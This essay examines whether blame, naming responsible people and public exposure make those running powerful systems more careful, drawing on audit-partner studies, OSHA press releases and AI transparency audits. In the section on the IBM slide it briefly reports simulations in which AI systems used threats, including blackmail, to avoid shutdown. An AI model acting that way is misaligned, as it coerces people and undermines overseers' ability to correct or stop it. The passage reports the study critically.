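# Blame and Public Exposure as Means of Overseeing Powerful Systems

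## The argument that accountability must be inescapable

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Parliaments use it on ministers, boards on executives, courts on companies and professional bodies on doctors. It matters most where a few people run something that can harm many others, such as a bank, an airline, a chemical plant or an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the people at risk can rarely check the work themselves. Blame and public exposure are two ways of enforcing accountability. One common view is that the people who run powerful systems take care only if someone is visibly responsible, failures become public, and the responsible person cannot escape the consequences.

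Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, adds that bad publicity wrecked her public image and career, a consequence no court imposed. If a later commissioner is tempted to find a post for a friend but remembers Cresson and decides against it, accountability has prevented something, and it would be useful to know which part of it did so. The deterrent might be that everyone knew her name, that the press reported the affair, that courts could punish her, or that leaving office did not end the matter.

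### What the word covers

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, because in political speech the word had come to mean almost anything good about a government. In his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A ministry that publishes its files is transparent, but Bovens does not count it as accountable unless a particular forum examines them and can respond.

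Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, meaning a loss that follows an adverse judgement. For him, a forum that could punish but never needs to is still a forum. This suits the inescapability argument, since only the possibility of a sanction can influence someone in advance.

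In practice, having to explain one's conduct and facing consequences for it don't always go together. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson 2022) quotes the political scientist Andreas Schedler's names for the two: answerability, the duty of officials to inform others about what they are doing and explain it, and enforcement, the capacity to impose sanctions on those who violate their duties. Ombudsmen are strong on answerability and weak on enforcement. In many countries they cannot formally punish anyone, yet Bovens notes that they can be very effective in securing redress. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi 2023) treats answerability as the core of accountability and enforcement as one goal among four, but it also cites a "purely coercive" variety in which the forum can inflict punishment and nobody has to explain anything. The inescapability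 argument is mostly about enforcement, with answerability serving chiefly as a way to find out whom to punish and for what.

Johnson identifies a problem with Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward. A president who denies owing anyone an explanation feels no such obligation. Read strictly, the definition places that president outside accountability altogether, though it is more natural to say the president is defying it. Johnson's other example is a factory that refuses to tell local residents what it releases into their water because no law requires it to. She proposes treating accountability as a practice that forums can start to build by making demands, before the actor accepts them. She seems right, since an actor could otherwise escape accountability simply by refusing to recognise the forum.

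Blame is also different from causal responsibility and legal liability. A person is causally responsible if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring about the harm. To blame them is to hold it against them. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the case of someone who commits a crime after long psychological trauma has blunted their moral faculties. An observer may believe that the person acted with ill intent and still think it unfair to blame them fully. Legal liability depends on what a court can order, and it can apply to people who did nothing wrong. Novelli and colleagues point out that under strict liability, one can be accountable without being morally responsible. Lechterman reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds a similar view, that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology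 has done. An argument about incentives depends on who expects to lose something, and that may be neither the person who caused the harm nor the person who deserves the blame.

### The argument in steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Care is costly. Testing a system again, delaying it or switching it off takes time and money from the people who run it, while much of the benefit goes to others.
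2. People take more care when they expect to answer for a failure.
3. They expect to answer only if others can identify them as responsible.
4. They expect to answer only if others can see the failure.
5. They expect to answer only if they cannot avoid the loss that follows an adverse judgement.
6. So where others cannot identify them or see the failure, or where they can avoid the loss, people take less care than they otherwise would.

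The argument depends mostly on its second step. Bovens holds that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies to it. Leverage here means how much the prospect of answering for a failure changes what the actor does beforehand. It depends on what the actor expects, which may differ from what the forum will do. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents act on the detailed reports. Head teachers nevertheless felt a growing obligation to account for themselves in public. Parents therefore had some leverage even though they mostly did not react. By the same reasoning, a forum that is ready to punish has no leverage over an actor who does not expect punishment.

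The third step is hard to satisfy in large organisations. Many people and committees contribute to a decision, and those who shaped a rule have often left before anyone discovers that it works badly. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Insiders know that an outsider looking at the result cannot tell whose conduct to examine.

The conclusion is weaker than the popular version, that people take care *only* when they cannot escape accountability, which the premises do not support. A pilot has her own safety to protect, and many engineers would be ashamed of bad work even if nobody ever traced it to them. Lechterman describes a use of "accountable" that names a virtue, a settled disposition to answer for one's conduct and welcome scrutiny, and someone with that virtue will be careful even when unwatched. The popular version needs the further premise that such motives give way once care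 becomes expensive, which is plausible for some organisations but is an empirical claim. The fifth step is also too absolute. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a large loss that one might avoid can matter as much as a small one that is certain.

### An ancient version and a modern one

Mount Royal University's *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014) reproduces four clauses on builders from the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the 18th century BC. If a builder fails to make a house firm and it collapses and kills the owner, the builder must die. If it kills the owner's son, the builder's son must die. If it kills a slave, the builder owes a slave of equal value. He must also replace any ruined property and rebuild the house at his own expense.

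The builder is one known man, a fallen house is hard to hide, and the penalty falls on his life, his family or his goods. Other clauses, in L. W. King's translation in the Ancient History Sourcebook's *Hammurabi's Code of Laws*, cover people who cannot pay. If a farmer is too lazy to maintain his dam and it floods the fields, he must be sold and the money used to replace the corn. If he still cannot replace it, the farmers whose corn he flooded divide him and his possessions among themselves. A judge who gives a wrong verdict through his own fault pays twelve times the fine he had set and is publicly and permanently removed from his seat. The builder clauses are less thorough because they do not cover a builder who moved away or died before the walls gave way. They also make no provision for hearing his explanation, so they provide what Schedler calls enforcement but not answerability.

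The text is well attested. French archaeologists found the main copy, a basalt pillar now in the Louvre, at Susa in Iran in the winter of 1901–02, and more than fifty other manuscripts of the laws survive. Its date is less certain. Mount Royal University's title gives 1772 BC, King's translation gives about 1780, and other accounts put it some decades later. Scholars still dispute whether the pillar carried legislation, a record of judgments or a work of legal scholarship. The text is therefore good evidence that someone in Babylon thought builders should face these penalties, but not that any builder did or that the penalties made Babylonian houses sturdier.

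The modern version is a single typed page, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Its provenance is much less certain than Hammurabi's. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, and the 1979 date rests on the poster's word. The poster later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archives searched for it several times for another enquirer, Jonty Wareing, and could not find it, though branch offices apparently produced a lot of material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". This probably repeats the version already in circulation and does not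 confirm it, since IBM's archivist could not find the page.

The photographs offer some evidence. Contributors to *IBM*, a thread on the Metabunk discussion forum, collected the faint text that shows through the paper. One passage sets out the computer's "mandate" and lists its accountability as "none whatsoever". Another includes "computer as manager" and "computer as god" among several "travesties". One contributor thinks the document is more likely to be a real internal handout than an elaborate hoax. That seems a fair reading, though a handout from one IBM workshop would not establish IBM policy.

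The slide's argument relies on an unstated premise, that only those who can answer for management decisions may make them. The reason, according to the inescapability argument, is that the prospect of a penalty cannot make a computer careful. A Metabunk contributor objected that whoever delegated authority to the machine is certainly accountable. If so, the slide's conclusion does not follow, provided that such a person exists and outsiders can find them. Bonderud (2025) discusses how easily that condition fails when a Tesla's software kills someone. Those who might be blamed include the regulator and the software's creators, and one interviewee fears that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

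The slide's premise is open to dispute too. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) broadly agrees that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be actors in Bovens's sense. It proposes treating a system's stated reasons as a stand-in for an account, which auditors can trace back to the design choices and training data behind it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Lechterman cites, hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. For the inescapability argument, deletion would count only if the prospect of it made the system more careful. In controlled simulations that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2025, which *Follow the Norm* mentions, AI systems with harmless business goals resorted to threats, including blackmail, to avoid a shutdown. This result is discouraging for the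 argument, because the prospect of a loss led the systems to try to escape it rather than take more care.

### What the argument leaves unsaid

Both versions assume that whoever is punished for the failure could have prevented it. This is reasonable for the Babylonian builder, since he put up the walls. Elsewhere, Hammurabi's laws excuse people for harm they did not cause. A trader's agent who is robbed by an enemy on the road owes nothing once he swears an oath, and a creditor faces a case if his prisoner dies of blows but not if the prisoner dies a natural death. The obvious exception is the builder's son, who dies for a house he may never have touched, and whose death can deter only because his father fears it. In a modern organisation, the person who takes the blame may have had little control over the system that failed. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone"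 for this position. Threatening such a person more severely may change who applies for the job, but it does not make the system any safer.

The argument also assumes that someone can still withhold something the actor needs, such as money, votes, a licence, a good name or liberty. This does not have to be the forum that passes judgement. Audit offices usually cannot enforce their own findings, but in Bovens's account parliament can put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the heads of the agencies. Lechterman cites an observation by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. This is probably because the governments can withdraw something the Bank depends on, and those people mostly cannot.

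A forum can lose that hold over time. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the act, and it prevents harm only because actors anticipate the judgement. An actor who will no longer need the forum by the time it judges has little reason to do so. If the harm is irreversible, even a just judgement cannot repair it.

Together, these assumptions and the numbered steps give six conditions for blame to make someone careful. A heavier penalty can partly make up for a lower chance of being penalized, but it cannot make up for a person's lack of control.

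1. Identified: people know who answers for the system, preferably before anything goes wrong.
2. Seen: the conduct and its failures reach people who can react to them.
3. Hurt: an adverse judgement costs the responsible person something they want to keep.
4. Unable to escape: they cannot avoid that cost by leaving, by shifting the liability or by placing the fault elsewhere.
5. Able to act: they have enough control over the system to prevent the failure.
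6. In time: the judgement comes while the harm can still be stopped or repaired, and while the forum still has something that the actor needs.

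## Naming a responsible person in advance

A person who learns only after a failure that others will trace it to her cannot go back and take more care. If a public name is to change her conduct, it has to be public before she does the work. Company audits show how this is meant to happen. An audit firm checks a company's accounts, and one of its partners, the engagement partner, leads the team and answers for the result. Suppose the company's managers are too optimistic about how many of their customers will pay. If investors know only the name of the audit firm, a later correction of the accounts embarrasses the firm, and few outsiders learn who led the audit. If the partner's own name is public, the theory predicts these steps:

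1. She expects outsiders to connect any later correction with her.
2. She expects to lose something when they do, such as future clients or her standing in the profession.
3. She therefore checks more, demands more evidence for the managers' estimates and resists pressure to accept a flattering figure.
4. Investors get more reliable accounts, perhaps at a higher price, because the extra work takes time.

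The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, reasoned this way when it decided to make audit firms name the partner on each audit. It also hoped that firms would choose partners more carefully and that investors would compare partners' records. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) recounts the long argument before the rule. The large accounting firms replied that naming partners publicly would add nothing, because partners already faced their firm's quality controls, PCAOB penalties and private lawsuits. PwC, one of the four largest, warned that partners worried about personal liability would become less willing to exercise judgement, which would raise costs without improving audits. The firms had an obvious interest in saying so, but the logic of their first point is sound, since being named changes what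 a partner does only if it adds to the loss she already expects.

### When having to answer improves judgement

The third step also assumes that people who expect to answer for a decision think about it better. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on this and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability produces self-critical thinking under rather narrow conditions. People must learn that they will have to answer before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience must care more about how they reach the decision than about how it turns out, and they must regard the audience as entitled to ask. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement or choice.

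The conditions make sense given how people cope with having to explain themselves. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment that supported three predictions. People who know their audience's views and have not yet committed themselves would move towards those views, because that is easiest. People who do not know the audience's views would try to anticipate objections from several sides. People who have already committed themselves would put their effort into defending what they have said. So an audit partner who hears in January that she must publicly answer for an audit she finished in December will probably spend her time defending it.

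Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, collect mixed findings on how accountability affects judgment. In some studies, people who expected to explain themselves matched their confidence more closely to their accuracy and took contrary evidence more seriously. In others, they became more committed to projects they had already spent money on, let uninformative details distract them, or avoided risk indiscriminately. The last effect matters for auditors because a frightened partner may order many extra checks but miss the useful ones.

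The case for judging people on their process rather than their results is also weaker than it was in 1999. There are still good reasons for it, since someone judged on results can suffer for bad luck or manipulate the results. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. But judging the process can turn into a ritual in which people learn to look rigorous, and later experiments found limited benefits even in the laboratory. In the three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), people judged on their process did better than people judged on results in simple tasks, where each clue adds its own amount to the answer,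 but not in complex tasks, where the clues have to be read together. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify a judgement only made people less confident in it.

Publishing a name meets few of these conditions by itself. The partner does know in advance that she will be identified, but her audience includes the client's managers, whose wishes she knows very well. Investors cannot see her working papers, so they can judge her only by whether the accounts later needed correcting. And no one has to ask her for an explanation, which may matter a good deal. A meta-analysis cited in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that the effect of accountability on people who rate others' performance varied with several factors, including whether researchers had only identified the raters or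 had also made them justify their ratings.

### Three countries that named their auditors

The naming of audit partners is the best natural experiment on naming, because several countries introduced it on a known date and changed little else about the audit. In the UK, the Companies Act required partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and benefits of requiring an engagement partner signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies in the last year before the rule and the first year under it, both alone and against companies in the US and other European countries.

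Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers use indirect measures, most commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries for income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash, such as a sale for which the customer has not yet paid. Many rest on estimates. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and property, and treat any difference between the actual and predicted accruals as abnormal. A large difference in either direction suggests that the managers manipulated the figures and the auditor allowed it, although an unusual year can also produce one.

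On this measure the British signature rule looks effective. In a sample of 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals fell by about 4% of a company's assets relative to those of the comparison companies. Audit fees rose as well. Both results fit the four steps. The Netherlands also introduced a partner signature under European Union rules, but Blay and colleagues examined the Dutch change in 2014 and, as Cunningham and colleagues report, detected no substantial change in audit quality.

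The US adopted a weaker rule. In 2009 the PCAOB considered requiring partners to sign audit reports personally, and in 2011 it proposed printing the partner's name in the report. After years of opposition from the accounting firms, it decided in 2015 that firms would name the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which they file with the PCAOB up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the US securities regulator. Partners still sign only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a board member who had wanted a signature, supported the form as a compromise. The rule applied to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017.

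Cunningham and colleagues began with a simple comparison of the first year with Form AP and the year before, at between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals fell slightly, as did a score that estimates the chance of a misstatement. Audit fees rose by about 4%, and auditors became slightly more likely to give an apparently wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. Burke and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018 and also found lower accruals and higher fees. They took the lower accruals as support for the PCAOB's argument.

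But the accruals might have fallen anyway. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at companies that the rule should not have affected:

effect of the rule = change at companies with a newly named partner − change at comparison companies

One main comparison group consisted of large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual shareholder meeting and posted the recording or transcript on their websites. The other consisted of companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

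Relative to the first group, the extra fall in abnormal accruals was 0.3% of assets, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 1.4%. That interval includes zero but not the fall of about 4% that Carcello and Li had estimated for the UK, so the American rule may have done some good, but probably much less than the British one appeared to do. Eight of the nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant improvement relative to either group. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings than good news, but accounting researchers dispute how well that measure works. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to those that reported just before the deadline or to a third group of UK companies.

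The averages may hide an effect on riskier audits. Abnormal accruals fell relative to both main comparison groups at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. Partners have the most to fear from being named on these audits, so the theory would predict this pattern. But it did not appear on the other measures of quality, and testing many subgroups will produce a few positive results by chance.

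### Why the results differ

One explanation is that signing affects partners in a way that being named in a database does not. The PCAOB argued in its original paper that signing itself has a psychological effect, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which wanted a signature, doubted that a separate form would make partners feel as accountable. The form also carries less legal risk. Accounting firms feared that naming the partner in the report could expose them to claims under US securities law, and they objected much less once the name had moved to Form AP. These differences are consistent with the gap between the UK and the US, but not with the results in the Netherlands, where partners signed and audits did not noticeably improve.

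Publishing the audit partner's name also may not matter much. *Tracking “Bad Actor” Audit Engagement Partners* (Frost, 2019) reports a story that Lauren Cunningham heard from a partner at one of the four largest firms. He did not expect the naming rule to change how he worked, because his hand was already almost shaking when he signed the firm's name. This is one man's remark at a conference, but if many partners feel as he does, signing for the firm was already influencing their work before their names were published.

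The lack of a control group explains only part of the disagreement. It explains the early American findings well, since most of them disappeared once researchers added a comparison group. It does not explain Carcello and Li's result, because they compared British companies with companies in other countries. But the British rule began during a financial crisis that may have affected accounts differently from one country to the next. The American comparison groups avoid this problem but have others. Companies that put their shareholder meetings online may differ from those that do not, and companies that report before the end of January tend to be in different industries from those that report later.

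The most persuasive explanation is that partners in some countries were already under more pressure than in others. American auditors face class actions and PCAOB inspections, whereas Cunningham and colleagues note that the UK prohibits class actions. Being publicly named may therefore have added more to what a British partner stood to lose. Three countries are too few to test this properly, and they differ in many other ways.

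The American study also covers only the first year. Misstatements took more than two years on average to come to light, so the researchers could not yet count them, and a partner's public record becomes informative only as it grows. Early evidence of investors' reactions was mixed. In one experiment, people were less willing to invest in a company whose audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. Another study, which looked at the real market, found no significant trading around the filing of the forms, even when the partner had changed.

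Such a record can also mislead. Phillip Austin, an audit executive at the accounting firm BDO, pointed out to Frost that a problem may become public because the partner did her job well. If investors avoid every partner linked to a correction, they punish those who insist on corrections, which is the opposite of what the rule is meant to do.

### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires more of a named person than an audit rule does. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators struggled to show which executive was responsible for what. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out the parts of the business he or she manages, and the firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager only if he or she failed to take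 the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

This "reasonable steps" duty comes closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Managers know before they make a decision that they may have to answer for it, the regulator is clearly entitled to ask, and it examines what they did as well as the outcome. The duty also spares managers who could not have prevented a failure. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a failed computer migration in 2018. Such fines have been rare, which could mean that managers take more care or that regulators find the duty hard to enforce.

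The government and the regulators are now making the regime lighter. The Treasury, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, all consulted on changes in July 2025. According to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), they aim to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. One change listed in Chambers' *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms* (2026) directly affects naming by giving firms up to six months to notify the regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities. Another concerns people who fill a senior post before they are approved. The firm used to need approval within 12 weeks, but now it need only apply within that time, and the person can stay in the role until the regulator decides.

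A second phase depends on new legislation. The Treasury proposed reducing the number of senior managers in the regime and removing the detailed statutory rules on providing and updating statements of responsibilities, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) explains. The regulators could then set lighter requirements of their own.

These changes probably have little effect on the incentives of a manager who knows what she is responsible for, but they make it harder for the regulator to identify her. The regulator's record of who runs what may be out of date for up to six months, and if something fails in that time, the firm has more room to argue about whose job it was. How much the second phase matters will depend on what the regulators replace the statutory detail with.

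### Named officers at AI developers

Naming someone serves another purpose when people use AI, because a system's recommendation can make them feel less responsible for the decision. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that teachers may feel less accountable when no one has said who checks the output, and that clear expectations about review make their responsibility plain before they decide. The same could apply when a company decides whether to release a model, because many teams contribute test results and each can assume that another will object.

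Some developers and lawmakers have assigned this responsibility, though seldom in a way that exposes an individual to an outside penalty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October 2024 that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would become its Responsible Scaling Officer. The version of its safety policy published that month gave the officer a part in approving the training and release of models. Anthropic had therefore publicly named a responsible person with real control. But the policy was the company's own, so it gave no regulator the power to question or fine him for doing the job badly.

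Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks, including among senior management. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and its civil penalties apply to the company. Neither goes as far as the British regime for banks, under which a regulator approves the responsible individual in advance and can later ask what steps that person took.

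## Making failures public

A named officer has little to fear from a failure that nobody outside the company hears about. Public exposure can supply the fear, but only if several things happen:

1. Someone detects the failure.
2. Someone who knows about it tells outsiders.
3. An audience notices and understands what went wrong.
4. Some of that audience react in a way that costs the responsible party something.
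5. The responsible party takes more care, and so do others who want to avoid the same treatment.

Even if each of the five steps in this chain succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of failures would lead to any change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But anticipating a response can have some of the same effect as receiving one. The head teachers in Bovens's example felt accountable to parents, most of whom never acted on the inspection reports.

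Outsiders never learn of many failures. In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate. For AI, outsiders mostly rely on what users, journalists and companies choose to report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The increase could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that people report more of the failures they see. Many people will see a customer-service chatbot give absurd answers, but a failure during a company's internal testing may have no witnesses outside the company.

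### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that making failures public can work at every step comes from OSHA. In May 2009 its headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection passed $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. OSHA never told the public about these cutoffs. Each release described the violations and implied that the employer was putting its workers in serious danger. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

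In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. A plant fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it is far more likely to appear in a press release, so publicity is almost random close to the cutoff. Johnson looked at what OSHA's inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. If the neighbours of plants just above the cutoff had fewer violations than the neighbours of plants just below it, publicity was the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

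In Johnson's 2017 working paper, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, a fall of 73%. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published version, gives the same percentage and compares it with ordinary inspections, which reduce later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Employers therefore seem to have improved more after a neighbour was publicly shamed than they would have after being inspected themselves. Serious accidents also became less common.

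The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, up from 40 or more in the working paper. The estimate probably grew because the later work counted more distant workplaces. Johnson's 2022 slides on the paper show an effect up to 50 km away. The figure of 210 therefore depends heavily on how far the news travelled, and it is less certain than the finding that violations fell close to the publicised plant. It also applies to fines near the cutoff, which only about 1% of inspections reached.

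Employers may have responded because they feared what their workers would do with such news, or because the press release reminded them that OSHA issues fines. Johnson partly separated these explanations by comparing areas with strong and weak unions. He measured union strength by the share of workers in unions and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which lets workers decline to pay union fees. Nearby employers improved substantially where unions were strong, even if they had no union of their own, but did not improve at all where unions were weak.

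A reminder about fines should have worked in both kinds of area, so the difference suggests that the effect came through workers. This is not conclusive, because workers with union support may also find it easier to complain to OSHA, and complaints trigger about 30% of its inspections. On either explanation, the publicity changed conduct only where workers could make use of it, and employers in weak-union areas could safely ignore similar stories in their local papers.

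OSHA later scaled back the policy. In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2023 interview *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson said that monthly releases fell from a few dozen to four or five after his study period ended in 2014, and that the first Trump administration had cut the practice dramatically. Local newspapers have also been disappearing, so an agency that revived the policy today would have fewer reporters to send its press releases to. The releases had a larger effect where local newspapers were strong, and Johnson cited work by Jonas Heese and colleagues, who found that companies broke more rules after their local newspaper closed.

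### What executives said they lost

Fisse and Braithwaite (1983), in *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, interviewed people at 17 transnational corporations that, unlike the neighbouring employers, had already gone through a public crisis over allegations of harmful conduct. Only a few of these crises had any financial impact. Executives talked instead about the loss of their own and their company's prestige, falling morale, distraction from ordinary work and the humiliation of the witness box.

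All 17 cases produced some worthwhile reform, although many companies made piecemeal changes and only five cases ended in a criminal conviction. This is weaker evidence than Johnson's because Fisse and Braithwaite had no comparison group, chose companies that had already been through a crisis, and relied largely on the companies' own accounts of their improvement. Executives who want to avoid heavier fines also have a reason to say that publicity is punishment enough.

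Still, the finding helps explain why an executive might fear publicity more than a fine. A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, but publicity damages the standing of the manager who decided to skip the repairs. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA who called its press-release policy "regulation by shaming", heard from the chief executive of a big company who did not care about OSHA's fines but dreaded a press release. Fisse and Braithwaite wanted courts to use this fear deliberately, by ordering companies to publish details of their offences and disclose whom they had disciplined and what they had reformed.

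### Naming the makers of facial-analysis software

The best-known test of public naming in AI began with *Gender Shades* (2018). In this audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the published results named the companies.

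Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. For darker-skinned women, Megvii's error rate had fallen from about 35% to 4%, Microsoft's from 21% to under 2% and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 23%. These error rates were similar to those of the named companies in the first audit.

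The comparison is limited because the first audit didn't include Amazon or Kairos, which may also have been improving from a worse position. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used. Even so, general progress in the technology is unlikely to explain such large improvements within months, when two competitors in the same market still did so badly.

Conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could buy access to the software and test it, so the companies could not stop testers from finding errors. The tests produced a single error rate that a journalist or a customer could understand, and engineers knew how to reduce it. Amazon publicly disputed the auditors' methods after being named.

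In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and the protests against the police that followed, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year. Amazon later extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that inferred people's gender, age and emotions. The audits had given critics good evidence, but by then a much broader political movement was pressing the companies, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed.

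General-purpose AI models are harder to audit this way. Many developers offer only restricted access, few release their training code, and a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the earlier conversation, according to Help Net Security. An auditor can test a classifier on the same photographs every year and count its mistakes, but newspaper readers have no comparably simple number for judging whether a general-purpose model is safe.

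### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have repeatedly graded AI companies on how much they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it shares about its main foundation model, a large AI model that can serve many purposes. The information covers the data and computing power behind the model, its risks, and how people use it. The researchers hoped the scores would encourage developers to share more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results so far.

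| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public material | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote their own reports | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 companies wrote reports, researchers wrote 6 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

Much of the movement in the averages comes from changes in method, so they are weak evidence that grading worked for one year and then stopped. In 2024 companies could earn points by putting previously unpublished information in their reports, and on average they did so for about 17 of the 100 questions, so the index did increase disclosure.

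In 2025 the researchers made the questions harder. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had already raised the possibility of stricter thresholds, because most developers now met many of the existing ones. The researchers also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored poorly. They asked 23 companies for a report and got 7, half as many as the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mainly because they could supply facts that no outsider could have found. Unwilling companies may also be more secretive, since on six questions where only published material counted, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest.

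Tracking only the six companies scored in every edition of the index removes some of this noise. Between 2023 and 2025, AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. The six gained about 7 points on average despite the harder questions, but AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had both started near the bottom, account for all of that gain. The other four lost about 6 points on average. All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

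At least two companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 on questions that had stayed the same, so harder questions cannot explain the change. OpenAI said in 2024 that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, which do not show how common such reversals were.

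I would be too generous to the index if I ignored that companies have more reason to withhold information than they used to. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies now treat their computing resources as a competitive secret.

A low score does them little harm by comparison. Five of the largest developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 points each and evidently tolerated even an embarrassing rank.

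In mid-October 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame still treated the 2025 edition as current. Its *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A company could earn full marks for candidly describing a dangerous system.

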